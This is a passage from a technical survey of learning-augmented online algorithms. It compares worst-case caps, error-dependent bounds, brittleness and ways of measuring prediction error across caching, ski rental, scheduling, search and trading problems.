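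The random part begins only after about H_k prediction-guided misses, and on average it adds no more than that number again. Switching therefore at most doubles the guided part, and a chain with error e has expected length at most

min{1 + 2S(e), 2H_k}.

The last step is to add up the chains. Because S grows more and more slowly, a given total error does the most damage when it is spread evenly, with η/Q on each chain. The optimum is at most Q, so η/Q is at most ε. It is also at least Q/2, so the number of chains is at most twice the optimum. The result is the earlier bound on the competitive ratio, with S(ε) in place of √(5ε):

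2 · min{1 + 2S(ε), 2H_k}.

The outer factor of 2 remains even when the predictions are perfect, so the guaranteed consistency is 2, compared with 1 for the obedient rule.

Chains never cross from one phase to the next, so the cap also limits the damage that errors in one phase can do to the whole run. If the predictor fails completely for an hour and then recovers, the phases in that hour have chains of up to 2H_k, while the other phases keep the shorter chains that their own errors allow. This answers a common worry about error curves, that a few enormous errors will dominate the total and make the bound useless for the whole run.

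The designer can also move the switching point from H_k to γH_k for any positive γ. By the same argument, the cap becomes 2(1 + γ)H_k, and the factor in front of S(ε) changes from 2 to 1 + 1/γ. (The printed theorem has γH_k where its proof gives (1 + γ)H_k.) For 1,000 pages, γ = 1/2 lowers the cap from 30 to about 22 but makes the error curve 50% steeper. The guaranteed ratio at zero error stays at 2. Tightening this cap therefore weakens the guarantee when the predictions are moderately wrong, and comparing only consistency and robustness would not show this.

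Later work showed that much of this loss came from the particular algorithm. The algorithm in *Near-Optimal Bounds for Online Caching with Machine Learned Advice* (Rohatgi, 2019) follows the predictor only once in each chain, when the clean page arrives, and evicts at random after that. If the predictions are reasonably good, the first evicted page returns, if at all, near the end of the phase, when few candidates remain. The error curve then grows with the logarithm of ε instead of its square root. Chen and colleagues report that the cap also falls, from 4H_k to 2H_k + 4, so relying less on the predictor improved both guarantees in this case.

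Wei's simpler approach simulates the obedient rule and a capped algorithm side by side and, on each miss, evicts a page that the one with fewer misses so far doesn't hold. It has at most twice as many misses as the better of the two, plus a constant. Combining them randomly reduces the factor of 2 to 1 + δ for any small δ, but adds a fixed number of misses that is larger for smaller δ. The randomized version has a consistency of 1 + δ and a cap of (1 + δ)H_k, where H_k is the best that any algorithm can achieve without predictions, so a cap worsens performance very little in caching.

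### The price of a cap in other problems

Caching is a favourable case. Since 2020, researchers have worked out how much consistency a designer must give up to get a given cap for several other problems. An algorithm shows that a pair of guarantees is possible, and a lower bound limits what any algorithm can guarantee. Where the two match, they form a frontier, on which no algorithm can improve one guarantee without weakening the other.

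For deterministic ski rental, the frontier is the one already described, on which a consistency of 1 + λ requires a cap of 1 + 1/λ. Wei and Zhang also settle the randomized case. They treat the probability of buying on each day as an unknown. Both guarantees then become linear inequalities in these unknowns, and whether a pair of guarantees is achievable becomes a linear program, which they solve by hand. An algorithm with cap γ must have a consistency of at least

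γ · ln(1 + 1/(γ − 1)),

and for expensive skis, the randomized rule of Kumar and colleagues achieves this. A cap of 2 costs 39 percent when the forecast is perfect, a cap of 5 costs 12 percent, and a cap of 10 costs about 5 percent. So for ski rental, a loose cap is cheap insurance, and each further tightening costs more than the last. Li and colleagues call the deterministic rule only weakly optimal, because the frontier considers just the worst forecast, and they design rules that also do as well as possible for each particular forecast.

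In one scheduling problem, a single machine runs n jobs of unknown length, which can be paused and resumed, and the goal is to minimize the sum of their finishing times. Without predictions, the best deterministic method is round-robin, which divides the machine equally among the unfinished jobs and has a competitive ratio of 2 − 2/(n + 1). If each job has a predicted length, a scheduler can instead run the shortest predicted job first.

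Suppose every job is predicted to take one hour. To be optimal if the prediction is right, the scheduler must finish one job before starting the next. If the first job does take an hour but the others need almost no time, all n jobs finish after about an hour, whereas the best schedule would have finished the short ones almost immediately. The ratio between the two schedules' total completion times is close to n. Perfect consistency therefore rules out any cap below n, and every scheduler that never leaves the machine idle already achieves a cap of n.

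Giving up a little consistency might help a great deal. Wei and Zhang prove that a scheduler with consistency 1 + δ has a cap of at least

(n + n(n + 1)δ) / (1 + δ(n + 1)(n + 2)/2).

For 100 jobs, this lower bound falls from 100 at δ = 0 to 3.8 at δ = 0.01. However, the formula is known to be tight only at the two ends, for perfect consistency and for round-robin. Kumar and colleagues' algorithm, which combines a scheduler that follows the predictions with round-robin, guarantees only the trivial bound of 100 at δ = 0.01. These two results don't show whether the best achievable worst-case guarantee at δ = 0.01 is closer to 4 or to 100.

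For two jobs, Wei and Zhang find the full optimal trade-off between consistency and the worst-case cap. An algorithm with consistency 1 + δ can have a cap as low as 1 + 1/(1 + 6δ), for δ up to 1/3. With perfect consistency, the lowest possible cap is therefore 2. The earlier algorithm's cap grew without limit as its consistency approached 1, but the problem doesn't require this.

The table shows the caps available to a designer who accepts a ratio of 1.1 when predictions are perfect. The caching row leaves out the fixed number of extra misses.

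| Problem | Best ratio without predictions | Best cap from these algorithms | No algorithm can go below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ski rental, deterministic | 2 | 11 | 11 |
| Ski rental, randomized | 1.58 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| Scheduling, 2 jobs | 1.33 | 1.63 | 1.63 |
| Scheduling, 100 jobs | 1.98 | 12 | 2.15 |
| Caching, 1,000 pages, randomized | 7.5 | 8.2 | 7.5 |

### When moving is expensive

The largest known trade-offs occur in metrical task systems, a broad class of problems. As in the problem that Rutten and colleagues study, a controller incurs a cost at each step for the state it chooses and for the distance it moves. Running a data centre is one example, since switching servers on and off has its own cost. The prediction is advice about which state to choose.

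*Optimal robustness-consistency tradeoffs for learning-augmented metrical task systems* (Christianson, Shen and Wierman, 2023) defines consistency slightly differently, comparing the algorithm's cost with the cost of following the advice, even when the advice isn't optimal. Its algorithm, DART, divides its probability between the advice and a robust baseline. When the baseline has a much lower total cost, DART moves probability towards it, but more slowly the further apart the two are. DART's cost stays within a factor of 1 + δ of the advice's and 2^(O(1/δ)) of the baseline's, so the worst-case cap is exponential in 1/δ.

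They also prove that no algorithm can avoid the exponential, using an example on a line. The states are the points 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the controller starts at 1. At step t, only 0 and 2^t are allowed. The advice is always to move right, to 2^t. The optimal solution is to move to 0 at the start, a distance of 1, and stay there.

The controller can't safely do the same, because the next step might allow only the point 2^t. The advice would then have been right, and a controller at 0 would incur a cost of 2^t to catch up. To stay within 10 percent of the advice in every such case, the controller can move at most five percentage points of its probability to 0 per step, while the distances double. After 20 steps, its expected cost is at least 104,000 times the optimum. If it may exceed the advice by 20 percent, this lower bound falls to about 204 times the optimum, and at 50 percent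 it falls to 6.5 times.

Following advice almost exactly can lead to very high costs when each mistaken move makes the way back longer. Allowing the algorithm to cost somewhat more than the advice when the advice is good greatly lowers the worst-case cap. At the far end of this tradeoff, a switching algorithm from Antoniadis and colleagues costs at most 9 times as much as the advice and at most 9 times as much as the baseline, so its bound has no exponential term.

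The example requires a very large space, though. For δ = 0.1, its furthest point is about a million times as far from 0 as the starting point. Christianson and colleagues show that if no two states are more than D apart, DART's total cost is at most a multiple of order 1/δ of the baseline's, plus a fixed amount of order D/δ. In a long-running system of modest size, that fixed amount may hardly matter. They also prove a cap of order k/δ for the k-server problem, in which one of k servers must travel to each request.

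Rutten and colleagues study a version of the problem in which the costs needn't be convex but must rise at a minimum rate away from the best point. They prove that for certain combinations of that rate and the desired consistency, no deterministic algorithm has a finite cap. They also prove that an algorithm with no memory of earlier steps can't benefit from predictions while keeping a cap. A designer who wants both guarantees in such a system must therefore give up some consistency and keep a record of past advice, so the cap affects the design from the beginning.

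### Where the argument stops

Someone who cares only about the worst case is better off ignoring the predictor, because a cap can be worse than the guarantee available without predictions. This is true of the hedging skier's cap of 3 and of every row in the table. For a cache of 1,000 pages, Predictive Marker has a cap of 30 and Rohatgi's algorithm has a cap of 19, while an algorithm that ignores predictions can guarantee 7.5.

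Defenders of caps want to use the predictor without risking an unlimited loss, and a cap somewhat above the baseline may be a reasonable tradeoff for that. In caching, the gap between the cap and the baseline has almost disappeared. *Robustifying Learning-Augmented Caching Efficiently without Compromising 1-Consistency* (2025) describes a capped algorithm that is still optimal with perfect predictions, and Chen and colleagues bring the cap for such an algorithm to within a constant of H_k. The 100-job scheduler in the table is harder to defend, because its cap is 12 and the baseline is 1.98.

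A cap can also be too loose to matter. Lykouris and Vassilvitskii remark that even the best randomized ratio for caching, which is of order log k, is much higher than the ratios observed on real inputs. If a system normally runs at a ratio of 1.3, a guarantee that it will never exceed 30 rules out extreme failures but still allows performance far worse than usual.

The argument for caps also depends on large errors being the dangerous ones. A cap sets no tighter limit for small errors, and Benomar and Perchet prove that an algorithm can achieve an optimal tradeoff between consistency and robustness and still be brittle.

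## The case for putting the error curve first

Consistency covers exact predictions, and a cap covers the worst possible prediction. Ordinary forecasts almost always fall between the two, such as a sales forecast that is off by 4 percent or a train arrival time that is predicted two minutes too early. When the predicted quantity can take any value in a range, like a distance or a price, an exact match practically never happens, so the consistency guarantee almost never applies in practice.

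Researchers who put the error curve first therefore want a guarantee for small and moderate errors. Benomar, Croissant and colleagues (2025) argue in *Pareto-Optimality, Smoothness, and Stochasticity in Learning-Augmented One-Max-Search* that a brittle algorithm is unsuitable for any practical use, because "perfect oracles do not exist in the real world".

Benomar and Perchet define brittleness for an algorithm whose worst ratio, over all inputs x and predictions y, is exactly r. The algorithm is brittle if, for every ε > 0,

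sup { ALG(x, y)/OPT(x) : |x − y| ≤ εx } = r.

Here "sup" means the highest value the ratio reaches or approaches. Limiting the predictor to errors of 1 percent, or even one part in a million, doesn't lower the worst ratio. The altered ski-rental rule, whose ratio jumped from 1.5 to 1.7 under a cap of 3, is sensitive to small errors but not brittle.

### A searcher who turns back one step too soon

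The line-search algorithm shows where such a jump comes from. *Online Search With a Hint* (Angelopoulos, 2020) gives the general version, in which the searcher's trips alternate in direction and each is b times as long as the one before, with b at least 2. On one of these trips, the searcher turns around exactly at the predicted position, a distance D away.

Suppose the target is there. The earlier trips had lengths D/b, D/b² and so on, which add up to at most D/(b − 1). The searcher walked each of them out and back and then walked D to the target, so the ratio is at most 1 + 2/(b − 1) = (b + 1)/(b − 1).

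Now suppose the target is just beyond the predicted position. The searcher turns around in front of it, walks D back to the start, goes bD in the other direction, returns, and walks D again before finding it. The detour adds 2(b + 1)D, and the ratio approaches

(b + 1)/(b − 1) + 2(b + 1) = 1 + 2b²/(b − 1).

This is also the algorithm's cap, because the worst place for a target is always just beyond a turning point.

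With b = 3, the consistency is 2 and the cap is 10. If the prediction is 81 steps to the right, the searcher turns at 1 on the right, 3 on the left, 9 on the right, 27 on the left, 81 on the right and 243 on the left. The table shows what happens for five targets.

| Target | Prediction error | Distance walked | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 right | 1 | 160 | 2.00 |
| 81 right | 0 | 161 | 1.99 |
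| 82 right | 1 | 810 | 9.88 |
| 81 left | 162 | 323 | 3.99 |
| 729 right | 648 | 1,457 | 2.00 |

A prediction that misses by one step on the wrong side makes the searcher travel more than twice as far as one that gets the direction wrong. This is also worse than the guarantee of 9 the searcher would have had by ignoring the prediction and doubling each trip. A prediction that is nine times too short does no harm, because it produces the same turning points as a correct one.

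Predicting too far is much safer than predicting too near. Benomar and Perchet show that if the searcher expects the target at distance y and it is really at x, somewhat closer in the same direction, the ratio is about 1 + 2y/((b − 1)x). With b = 3, a prediction of twice the true distance gives a ratio of only 3. The ratio rises gradually as the prediction overshoots but jumps as soon as it falls short, and a guarantee stated in terms of |x − y| has to cover both cases.

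The brittleness also hurts average performance. If small errors fall equally often on both sides, the searcher with b = 3 has an average ratio of about 6. A searcher who ignores the prediction, draws the length of the first trip from a suitable random distribution and doubles the length of each later trip has an expected ratio of about 5.3, wherever the target is. So using a predictor that is always accurate to within a fraction of a percent can be worse than using no predictor.

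The algorithm is nevertheless Pareto-optimal. Angelopoulos proves that a cap limits how much longer each trip can be than the last. The trips before the one that reaches the prediction therefore can't be too short, and their combined length makes the consistency at least (b + 1)/(b − 1). (This fraction is upside down in the paper's introduction but correct in the theorem.) Benomar and Perchet's proof of brittleness applies to this particular algorithm, and they show that aiming a random distance past the prediction removes the brittleness but makes consistency somewhat worse.

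### A trader who waits for the predicted peak

In one-way trading, every Pareto-optimal algorithm is brittle. A trader has one dollar to convert into euros. Exchange rates between 1 and a known maximum M appear one at a time. At each rate, the trader may convert any part of what is left, and cannot reverse the conversion later. The trader must convert the rest at the last rate, which may be as low as 1. The optimal choice is to convert everything at the highest rate, p\*, so the ratio is p\* divided by the euros obtained. The prediction, p̂, is a forecast of p\*.

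*Overcoming Brittleness in Pareto-Optimal Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Elenter, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2024) proves that every Pareto-optimal algorithm with cap r can have a ratio of r even when the actual peak is arbitrarily close to the prediction.

The trader wants to save as many dollars as possible for the predicted peak. With M = 100 and a cap of 4, the trader's euros plus remaining dollars must be worth at least p/4 whenever the rate reaches a new high p, because the rate might fall to 1 immediately afterwards. If the rate climbs smoothly, a trader who converts only the required minimum has converted a fraction ¼ · ln((p − 1)/3) of the dollars by the time the rate reaches any p above 4.

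Suppose the forecast is a peak of 100. Just before the rate gets there, this trader has converted about 87 percent of the dollar and would finish with 25 euros if the rate crashed then. If the rate does reach 100, they convert the remaining 13 percent and finish with about 37.5 euros, a ratio of 2.67. That is the best ratio a trader with a cap of 4 can achieve on this sequence, and only by having converted the bare minimum before the peak. But if the rate peaks at 99.99, the same trader finishes with 25 euros and a ratio of 4, which is worse than the 3.63 or so that the best algorithm without predictions guarantees.

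The general proof has the same structure. Elenter and colleagues start with a rising sequence on which the prediction is exact and the algorithm's ratio equals its consistency. If the second-to-last rate is more than ε below p̂, they insert a rate of p̂ − ε. Let p be the rate just before the peak, w the fraction already converted and s the euros obtained so far. To respect the cap if the rate now collapses, the algorithm must convert at least

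ω = (p − r(s + 1 − w)) / (r(p − 1)).

If it converts exactly ω on any such sequence, an adversary can end the rise there. The peak is then within ε of the prediction, and the ratio is exactly r.

Otherwise, the algorithm converts more than ω on every such sequence. A second algorithm could then convert only ω at rates just below p̂ and keep the difference for p̂ itself, where each dollar buys more euros. It would respect the same cap and do better when the prediction is exact, which contradicts the assumption that the first algorithm was Pareto-optimal.

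The theorem guarantees a jump for at least one forecast, but not for every forecast. In simulations with M = 100 and a cap of 4, however, Elenter and colleagues found that the standard Pareto-optimal algorithm also jumped to 4 for a randomly chosen forecast of 67.8 when the actual peak was slightly lower.

Contract scheduling, in which a system must have a usable answer ready whenever someone interrupts it, has the same weakness. The system runs a program repeatedly, doubling the time allowed for each run, and times the runs so that one finishes at the predicted moment of interruption. If the prediction is 100 seconds and is correct, a 50-second run has just finished, and the ratio of the interruption time to the longest finished run is 2. If the interruption comes a moment early, the longest finished run took 25 seconds, and the ratio is 4. Here the ratio jumps only to the baseline without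 predictions, so the system loses just the benefit of the prediction.

Brittleness is itself a worst-case property, which weakens the argument from practice. The jump in one-way trading occurs when rates climb continuously and then collapse, and Elenter and colleagues say that such sequences never occur in real markets. They also tested 20 sequences of minute-by-minute Bitcoin rates, looking at peaks within 10 percent of the forecast. An algorithm designed to tolerate errors of that size beat the Pareto-optimal one on 12 sequences, by roughly 15 to 30 percent, and lost on the other 8 by at most about 10 percent. The advantage is real but much smaller than one might expect from the theorem.

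Some problems don't force a choice between Pareto-optimality and smoothness. In one-max search, where the trader must sell everything at a single price, Benomar and colleagues found an algorithm that achieves both. Zhao and colleagues state the general point more cautiously, saying that a Pareto-optimal pair of guarantees does not necessarily control performance when errors are small.

### Training the predictor on the error bound

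An error curve also helps the people who train the predictor. A cap is the same for every predictor, so it can't help them choose between two. A bound that depends on the error gives each predictor a score, and improving the score improves the algorithm's guarantee. Dallot, Emek and colleagues (2026) note in *Online Algorithms with Unreliable Guidance* that the loss functions used in machine learning originally motivated measuring prediction error in this field.

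An early example, *A Regression Approach to Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms* (2022), trains the predictor on a loss designed around the competitive ratio, then converts the error measured on samples into a bound on that ratio. Khodak, Balcan and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Predictions for Algorithms with Predictions*, turned the idea into a general method with two steps:

1. Find a bound U_t(x) on the algorithm's cost C_t(x) when it uses prediction x on instance t. The bound must be computable once the run is over, and easy to minimize.
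2. After each run, use a standard online learning method to update the prediction so that the total of these bounds stays low.

Online learning methods come with a limit on regret, which is the learner's total loss minus that of the best single prediction chosen with hindsight. If the regret after T instances is at most R, then

(1/T) Σ C_t(x_t) ≤ (1/T) Σ U_t(x_t) ≤ min over x of (1/T) Σ U_t(x) + R/T.

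The first inequality is the algorithm's error bound, and the second is the learning guarantee. Together they limit the whole system's average cost, even if nobody knows in advance how good the predictions will be.

Their first example is pairing the nodes on the two sides of a network so that the total weight of the pairs is as small as possible. The classical Hungarian method keeps a number, called a dual variable, for each of the n nodes, and it finishes sooner if these numbers start close to their optimal values. With m possible pairings, an earlier result bounds its running time, ignoring logarithmic factors, by m√n · min{η, √n}, where η is the sum of the errors in the predicted dual variables. Khodak and colleagues train on η alone. If no pairing has a weight above C, simple gradient descent has a regret of at most Cn√(2T) over T instances. The average excess error is therefore at most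 Cn√(2/T), which halves each time T quadruples. This bound holds even if an adversary chooses the instances.

The learner is compared with the best single prediction, which may be poor. When looking up items in a sorted list, for example, using a single prediction would mean guessing the same position every time. Khodak and colleagues therefore extend the method to predictions that depend on features of each instance, such as the day of the week. They also use it to learn the trust parameter λ. For a scheduling problem, they prove that the learner's average bound approaches that of the best fixed λ. An operator who faces the same problem many times therefore doesn't have to commit to an initial guess of λ.

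Their work gives another reason to avoid sudden jumps. A skier who plans to buy after x days pays much more if the season ends just after day x than if it ends just before. If an adversary can place such jumps anywhere, no learner can guarantee that its average regret falls to zero, so Khodak and colleagues have to assume that season lengths don't cluster too tightly around any one value.

Later researchers designed the prediction, the error measure and the algorithm together. *Learning-Augmented Online Minimization with Dual Predictions* (Coester, Tudose and Turoczy, 2026) studies metrical task systems. A predictor estimates the lowest possible cost of the rest of the sequence from each state the controller could be in. The controller then chooses the state with the lowest sum of moving cost, current cost and predicted future cost.

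The error measure compares the estimate made before each request with the one recomputed after it. The error for that step is the largest difference across states minus the smallest, and η is the total over all steps. A difference that is the same in every state counts as no error because it doesn't change the controller's ranking of the states. The controller's cost is at most OPT + η, because its cost is at most the initial estimate plus the sum of the largest differences, while the optimal cost is at least the initial estimate plus the sum of the smallest.

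Coester and colleagues prove that a predictor can learn good estimates from a number of samples that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. They also show why good estimates should exist, since estimates that were perfect yesterday have only a small error today if the two days' requests had similar costs.

One test of the method used bike-share trips in Manhattan, with 2 to 9 servers moving between ten points to meet requests. The training data covered the 731 days of 2023 and 2024, and the test data covered every day of 2025. Although the predictions were simple averages for each quarter of an hour, the method was close to optimal on average for every number of servers. Two classical algorithms did worse as the number of servers grew. In a second test, on buying parking permits for rainy days in New York, a related algorithm was also near-optimal. With nine types of permit,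 the best randomized algorithm without predictions had a ratio about 1.8 times as high.

### What an uncapped curve leaves open

The bound OPT + η has the same form as the obedient skier's, and it too gives no useful guarantee when the error is large. Coester and colleagues add a cap separately by combining their algorithm with one that ignores predictions.

Training on the error bound doesn't remove this problem, because it reduces only the average error. Suppose skis cost 100 to buy and 1 a day to rent, and two predictors each forecast 1,000 seasons. The first is wrong by 10 days every time. The second is exactly right in 999 seasons, but in the other it forecasts 99 days and the season lasts 9,099. Their average errors are 10 and 9, so training on OPT + η selects the second. But a skier who obeys the second predictor pays 9,099 in the bad season, when the optimum was 100. A hedging skier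 with λ = 1/2 would have paid 299.

*Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* uses a measure from finance, conditional value-at-risk, that is sensitive to such cases. It is the average over only the worst outcomes, such as the worst one in a thousand. For the errors of the two predictors, it is 10 for the first and 9,000 for the second, which reverses the ranking. The measure relies on a distribution of outcomes, which is itself a forecast and may be wrong, so the paper minimizes it only among algorithms that already satisfy a chosen cap.

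In the matching example, Khodak and colleagues dropped the cap from the training objective because taking a minimum makes the bound non-convex and harder to minimize, but the algorithm still had its cap when it ran. For ski rental and scheduling, they kept the minimum and used learning methods that can handle it. An algorithm can therefore be trained on an error bound and still have a cap, but someone who judges the system only by its training loss won't notice if the cap is missing.

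A good error curve also doesn't ensure that errors will be small. Coester and colleagues give a caching example in which a single request differs from the prediction. The predictor forecasts that page 1 will return soon, but page 2 arrives instead, and page 1 never comes back. As with page a in Lykouris and Vassilvitskii's example, the obedient rule never evicts page 1 and keeps missing on the other pages. The prediction error grows without limit because page 1 becomes more overdue with every request. Wei's capped algorithm then abandons the predictions. Its cap still holds, but because of one unexpected request, it does no better than an algorithm without predictions.

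## The objection that prediction error is badly measured

An error curve depends on how the analyst chooses to measure prediction error, and a different choice can make the same algorithm look steep, gentle or brittle. Zhao and colleagues note that two curves are comparable only if their error definitions, normalizations and benchmarks match.

### One skier, four measures

For the skier who follows the forecast, with skis that cost 100, the error could be the number of days by which the forecast missed, |y − x|, or that number divided by the optimal cost. It could also be the factor by which the forecast missed, the larger of y/x and x/y, which is 1 for a perfect forecast.

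The same purchases produce three different curves, depending on how the error is measured. If the error is η days, with η below 100, the worst ratio is 100/(100 − η). This curve is almost flat at first, reaches 2 at 50 days and rises to 100 at 99 days. Dividing the error by the optimum gives the straight line 1 + η/OPT. With the third measure, the ratio is never more than the factor by which the forecast is off. If the forecast is at least 100 and the season is shorter than 100, the skier pays 100, and 100/x is at most y/x. If the forecast is below 100 and the season lasts at least 100, the skier pays x, and x/100 is less than x/y.

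| Forecast, actual season | Days missed | Days missed / optimum | Factor | Obedient skier's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 days, 50 days | 50 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 100 days, 1 day | 99 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000 days, 2,000 days | 1,000 | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| 99 days, 10,000 days | 9,901 | 99 | 101 | 100 |

The miss of 1,000 days does no harm, because the skier should buy on the first day in either case. A fourth measure, the difference between the optimal costs of the predicted and actual seasons, |min{y, 100} − min{x, 100}|, gives this miss an error of zero. But it gives the last row an error of only 1, although that forecast makes the obedient skier pay 100 times too much.

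The hedging skier's rule is smooth when error is counted in days, but it is brittle under the fourth measure, which compares optimal costs. With λ = 1/2, a forecast of 99 days and a season of 10,000, the skier's ratio is 2.99, although the error is only 1 percent of the optimum. With more expensive skis, that percentage can be made as small as one likes while the ratio stays close to the cap of 3. Smoothness therefore depends on the error measure as well as the algorithm.

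*Online Interval Scheduling with Predictions* (2023), which studies an algorithm that accepts or rejects requests for time slots, like bookings for one meeting room, proposes three tests for a reasonable error measure. First, correcting part of a prediction must never increase the error. Second, the error must be at least the difference between the optimal values of the real and predicted inputs. Otherwise, every algorithm might do badly even when the measured error is tiny. Third, the error must not be too large. It should grow with the value of the best schedule that could be built from the wrongly predicted requests alone, and a big difference between the two optimal schedules shouldn't matter in itself. The fourth ski measure meets the second test's lower limit exactly but still misses the danger in the last row, so passing that test doesn't prove that a measure is good.

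An error measure can also follow the algorithm's performance too closely. *Permutation Predictions for Non-Clairvoyant Scheduling* (2022) predicts the best order for jobs of unknown length, and its error is the increase in the sum of finishing times from using the predicted order instead of the true one. This has the advantage of ignoring forecast errors that don't change the order. If two jobs take 1 and 10 hours and the forecasts are 5 and 6, the forecasts are off by 8 hours in total, but the order is right and the error is zero. If the jobs take 5 and 6 hours and the forecasts are 6 and 5, they are off by only 2 hours in total, but the order is wrong and the sum of finishing times rises from 16 to 17.

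On a single machine, though, following the predicted order gives an objective value of OPT + η by definition, so the error curve needs no proof. The main question is then whether a learner can make predictions with a small η. The paper addresses this with experiments and a bound on the number of samples the learner needs.

### Adding up many errors

Most online problems involve many predictions, so the analyst must also decide how to combine their errors. For caching, Lykouris and Vassilvitskii divide the total error by the optimal number of misses. They acknowledge that this may look unnatural and justify it by considering longer sequences.

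Playing a sequence of requests twice doubles the total error, but the predictor is no worse than before. Dividing by the number of requests would fix this, but anyone could then lower the error by padding the sequence. Ten blocks of the earlier example with pages a, b and c contain 1,010 requests and have a total error of about 1,010, and the obedient rule has 50 times as many misses as the optimum. Adding 100,000 correctly predicted requests for page a at the start causes no misses, because page a is already in the cache. The error per request falls from 1 to 0.01, but the ratio of misses is still 50. The error divided by the optimal number of misses also stays at about 50.

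If prediction error isn't normalized, a guarantee can weaken just because a system runs for longer. *Learning-Augmented Online Covering Problems* (Jabal Ameli, Sanità and Venzin, 2025) starts from algorithms whose ratio grows with the number of requests, and replaces that number with the prediction error η. For choosing between parking permits of different lengths, Coester and colleagues give the resulting deterministic ratio as order log η. They object that η may grow in proportion to the time horizon, whereas classical bounds depend only on the number of permit types. If a predictor is wrong on about 36 days every year, and each wrong day adds 1 to η, the base-2 logarithm of η rises from about 5 after one year to about 12 after a century, even though the predictor is no less accurate.

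The bound also depends on how heavily the error measure penalizes each error. Lykouris and Vassilvitskii analyze Predictive Marker with both absolute and squared errors. The chain length S(ε) in their bound is at most √(5ε) for absolute errors and the cube root of 14ε for squared errors. Suppose that for every optimal miss there is one prediction that is off by 1,000 steps. Then ε is 1,000 with absolute errors and 1,000,000 with squared errors, and the limits on S(ε) are about 71 and 241. If there are instead 1,000 predictions that are each off by one step, ε is 1,000 with both measures, and the limits are about 71 and 24. Both bounds are valid for the same run, so an analyst can use the smaller one.

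Some analysts use the largest single error instead of the sum. *Learning-Augmented Online Packet Scheduling with Deadlines* (2023) describes the limits of both measures. The sum doesn't distinguish one error of 100 from a hundred errors of 1. The largest error does, but it doesn't distinguish one error of 100 from a hundred errors of 100. The paper uses the largest error over all time steps, although it notes that this measure is large even when a job arrives just one time unit early.

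### Counting bad answers instead

Dallot and colleagues conclude that error measures are the wrong foundation for the field. In caching, some authors add up the distances between predicted and actual request times, while others count the pages on which the predicted and optimal cache contents differ. Nobody can rank results that use different measures. Analysts can also pick a measure that makes their algorithm look good or ignores realistic errors. This freedom rules out general impossibility results too, because a proof that no algorithm can have a better error curve applies only to the measure in the proof.

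There are impossibility results for a particular measure. In *On Smoothness Bounds for Non-Clairvoyant Scheduling with Predictions*, Zhao and Zomaya (2026) study how to finish all jobs as early as possible on machines of different speeds. They prove a lower bound of ⌈log η⌉ on the ratio and give an algorithm that matches it up to a constant factor. They also restrict smoothness to inputs on which the predictions are guaranteed to add information. But their lower bound does not cover other definitions of η, which is the gap that Dallot and colleagues have in mind.

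Dallot and colleagues propose a model without an error measure. With each request, the algorithm receives guidance, which is a suggested answer such as a page to evict. Each piece of guidance is bad with probability β, independently of the others. An adversary chooses the bad guidance and a helpful guide chooses the good guidance, and both know the whole request sequence. The competitive ratio is expressed as a function of β instead of the error, with consistency at β = 0 and robustness at β = 1.

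The ratio must hold on every stretch of the sequence, apart from a fixed additive amount. This property is called anytime competitiveness. If 5 percent of the guidance is bad in the morning and 50 percent in the afternoon, each period has its own guarantee. An algorithm that tested the predictor in the morning and adjusted its trust accordingly could do worse in the afternoon, so there is no reason to test in this model.

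Their drop-or-trust-blindly rule converts almost any prediction-free algorithm into one that uses guidance. At each request, the new algorithm ignores the guidance with probability λ and does what the original would have done. Otherwise it follows the guidance, as long as the original algorithm could have chosen the same answer. (Dallot and colleagues write their formulas with τ = 1 − λ, so a larger τ means more trust.) Applied to the Marker algorithm for caching, the rule has a ratio of at most

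min{2/((1 − λ)(1 − β)), 2H_k/(1 − (1 − λ)β), k},

plus up to 2k extra misses.

The first expression comes from the same chains of misses as in Predictive Marker. A chain ends when the algorithm follows good guidance, because it then evicts a page that doesn't return in that phase. This happens with probability (1 − λ)(1 − β) at each miss, so a chain has at most 1/((1 − λ)(1 − β)) misses on average. There are at most twice as many chains as misses by the optimal algorithm. The second expression accounts for the evictions in which the algorithm follows bad guidance, which are a share (1 − λ)β of the total. The limit of k applies to every algorithm that evicts only unmarked pages.

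For a cache of 1,000 pages and λ = 1/2, the guaranteed ratio is 4 if all the guidance is good, 8 if half of it is bad and 30 if all of it is bad. The ratio stays below the prediction-free baseline of 7.5 until about 47 percent of the guidance is bad. With λ = 0.1, it stays below the baseline until about 70 percent is bad, but the cap rises to 150.

Dallot and colleagues acknowledge two limitations. The first is that the model assumes independent coin tosses, even though they designed it to avoid assumptions about the predictor. Real failures often come in runs, for example when a predictor becomes outdated. Anytime competitiveness reduces this problem, since one can treat the whole bad period as a stretch with β = 1. The second limitation, which is harder to address, is that the model counts how often the guidance is bad but does not measure how bad it is. They concede that error measures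 describe errors in finer detail, especially in one-shot problems such as ski rental, where counting gives "deceptively simple guarantees".

Suppose the skier's only forecast is bad with probability β. Whatever rule the skier follows, the expected ratio is at most (1 − β) times the consistency plus β times the cap. This bound is 1.5 + 1.5β for the hedging skier with λ = 1/2, and 3 + 6β for the line searcher who doubles each trip. Both bounds are linear in β, so the searcher's rule looks as smooth as the skier's, even though the searcher's ratio triples when the target is one step beyond the prediction.

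### Predictions that are right some of the time

*Augmenting Online Algorithms with ε-Accurate Predictions* (Gupta, Panigrahi and colleagues, 2022) had already replaced the error with a probability. Each prediction is correct with probability at least ε, independently of the others, and can otherwise be arbitrarily wrong. The paper focuses mainly on small ε, where most predictions are wrong, and its algorithms don't need to know ε.

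In their version of caching, the predictor names the page in the cache whose next request is furthest in the future. When it is wrong, it names a random page. An algorithm that evicts the named page at every miss has a ratio of order 1/ε. Their better algorithm waits until the predictor has named a page twice before evicting it, and if it has to evict something sooner, it picks a random unmarked page. This helps because the page whose next request really is furthest away usually stays the same for a while, so the predictor tends to name it again, but it rarely names the same wrong page twice. With some further steps for cases where that page changes quickly, the ratio falls to order log(1/ε). Ignoring constant factors, that is about 5 instead of 100 when ε = 0.01.

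The bound of order 1/ε also holds if an adversary chooses the wrong predictions. The proof of the better bound requires the wrong predictions to be spread out over the pages, because an adversary could otherwise name the same useful page twice. Dallot and colleagues criticize the assumption of random errors because it leaves out structured mistakes such as mislabelling.

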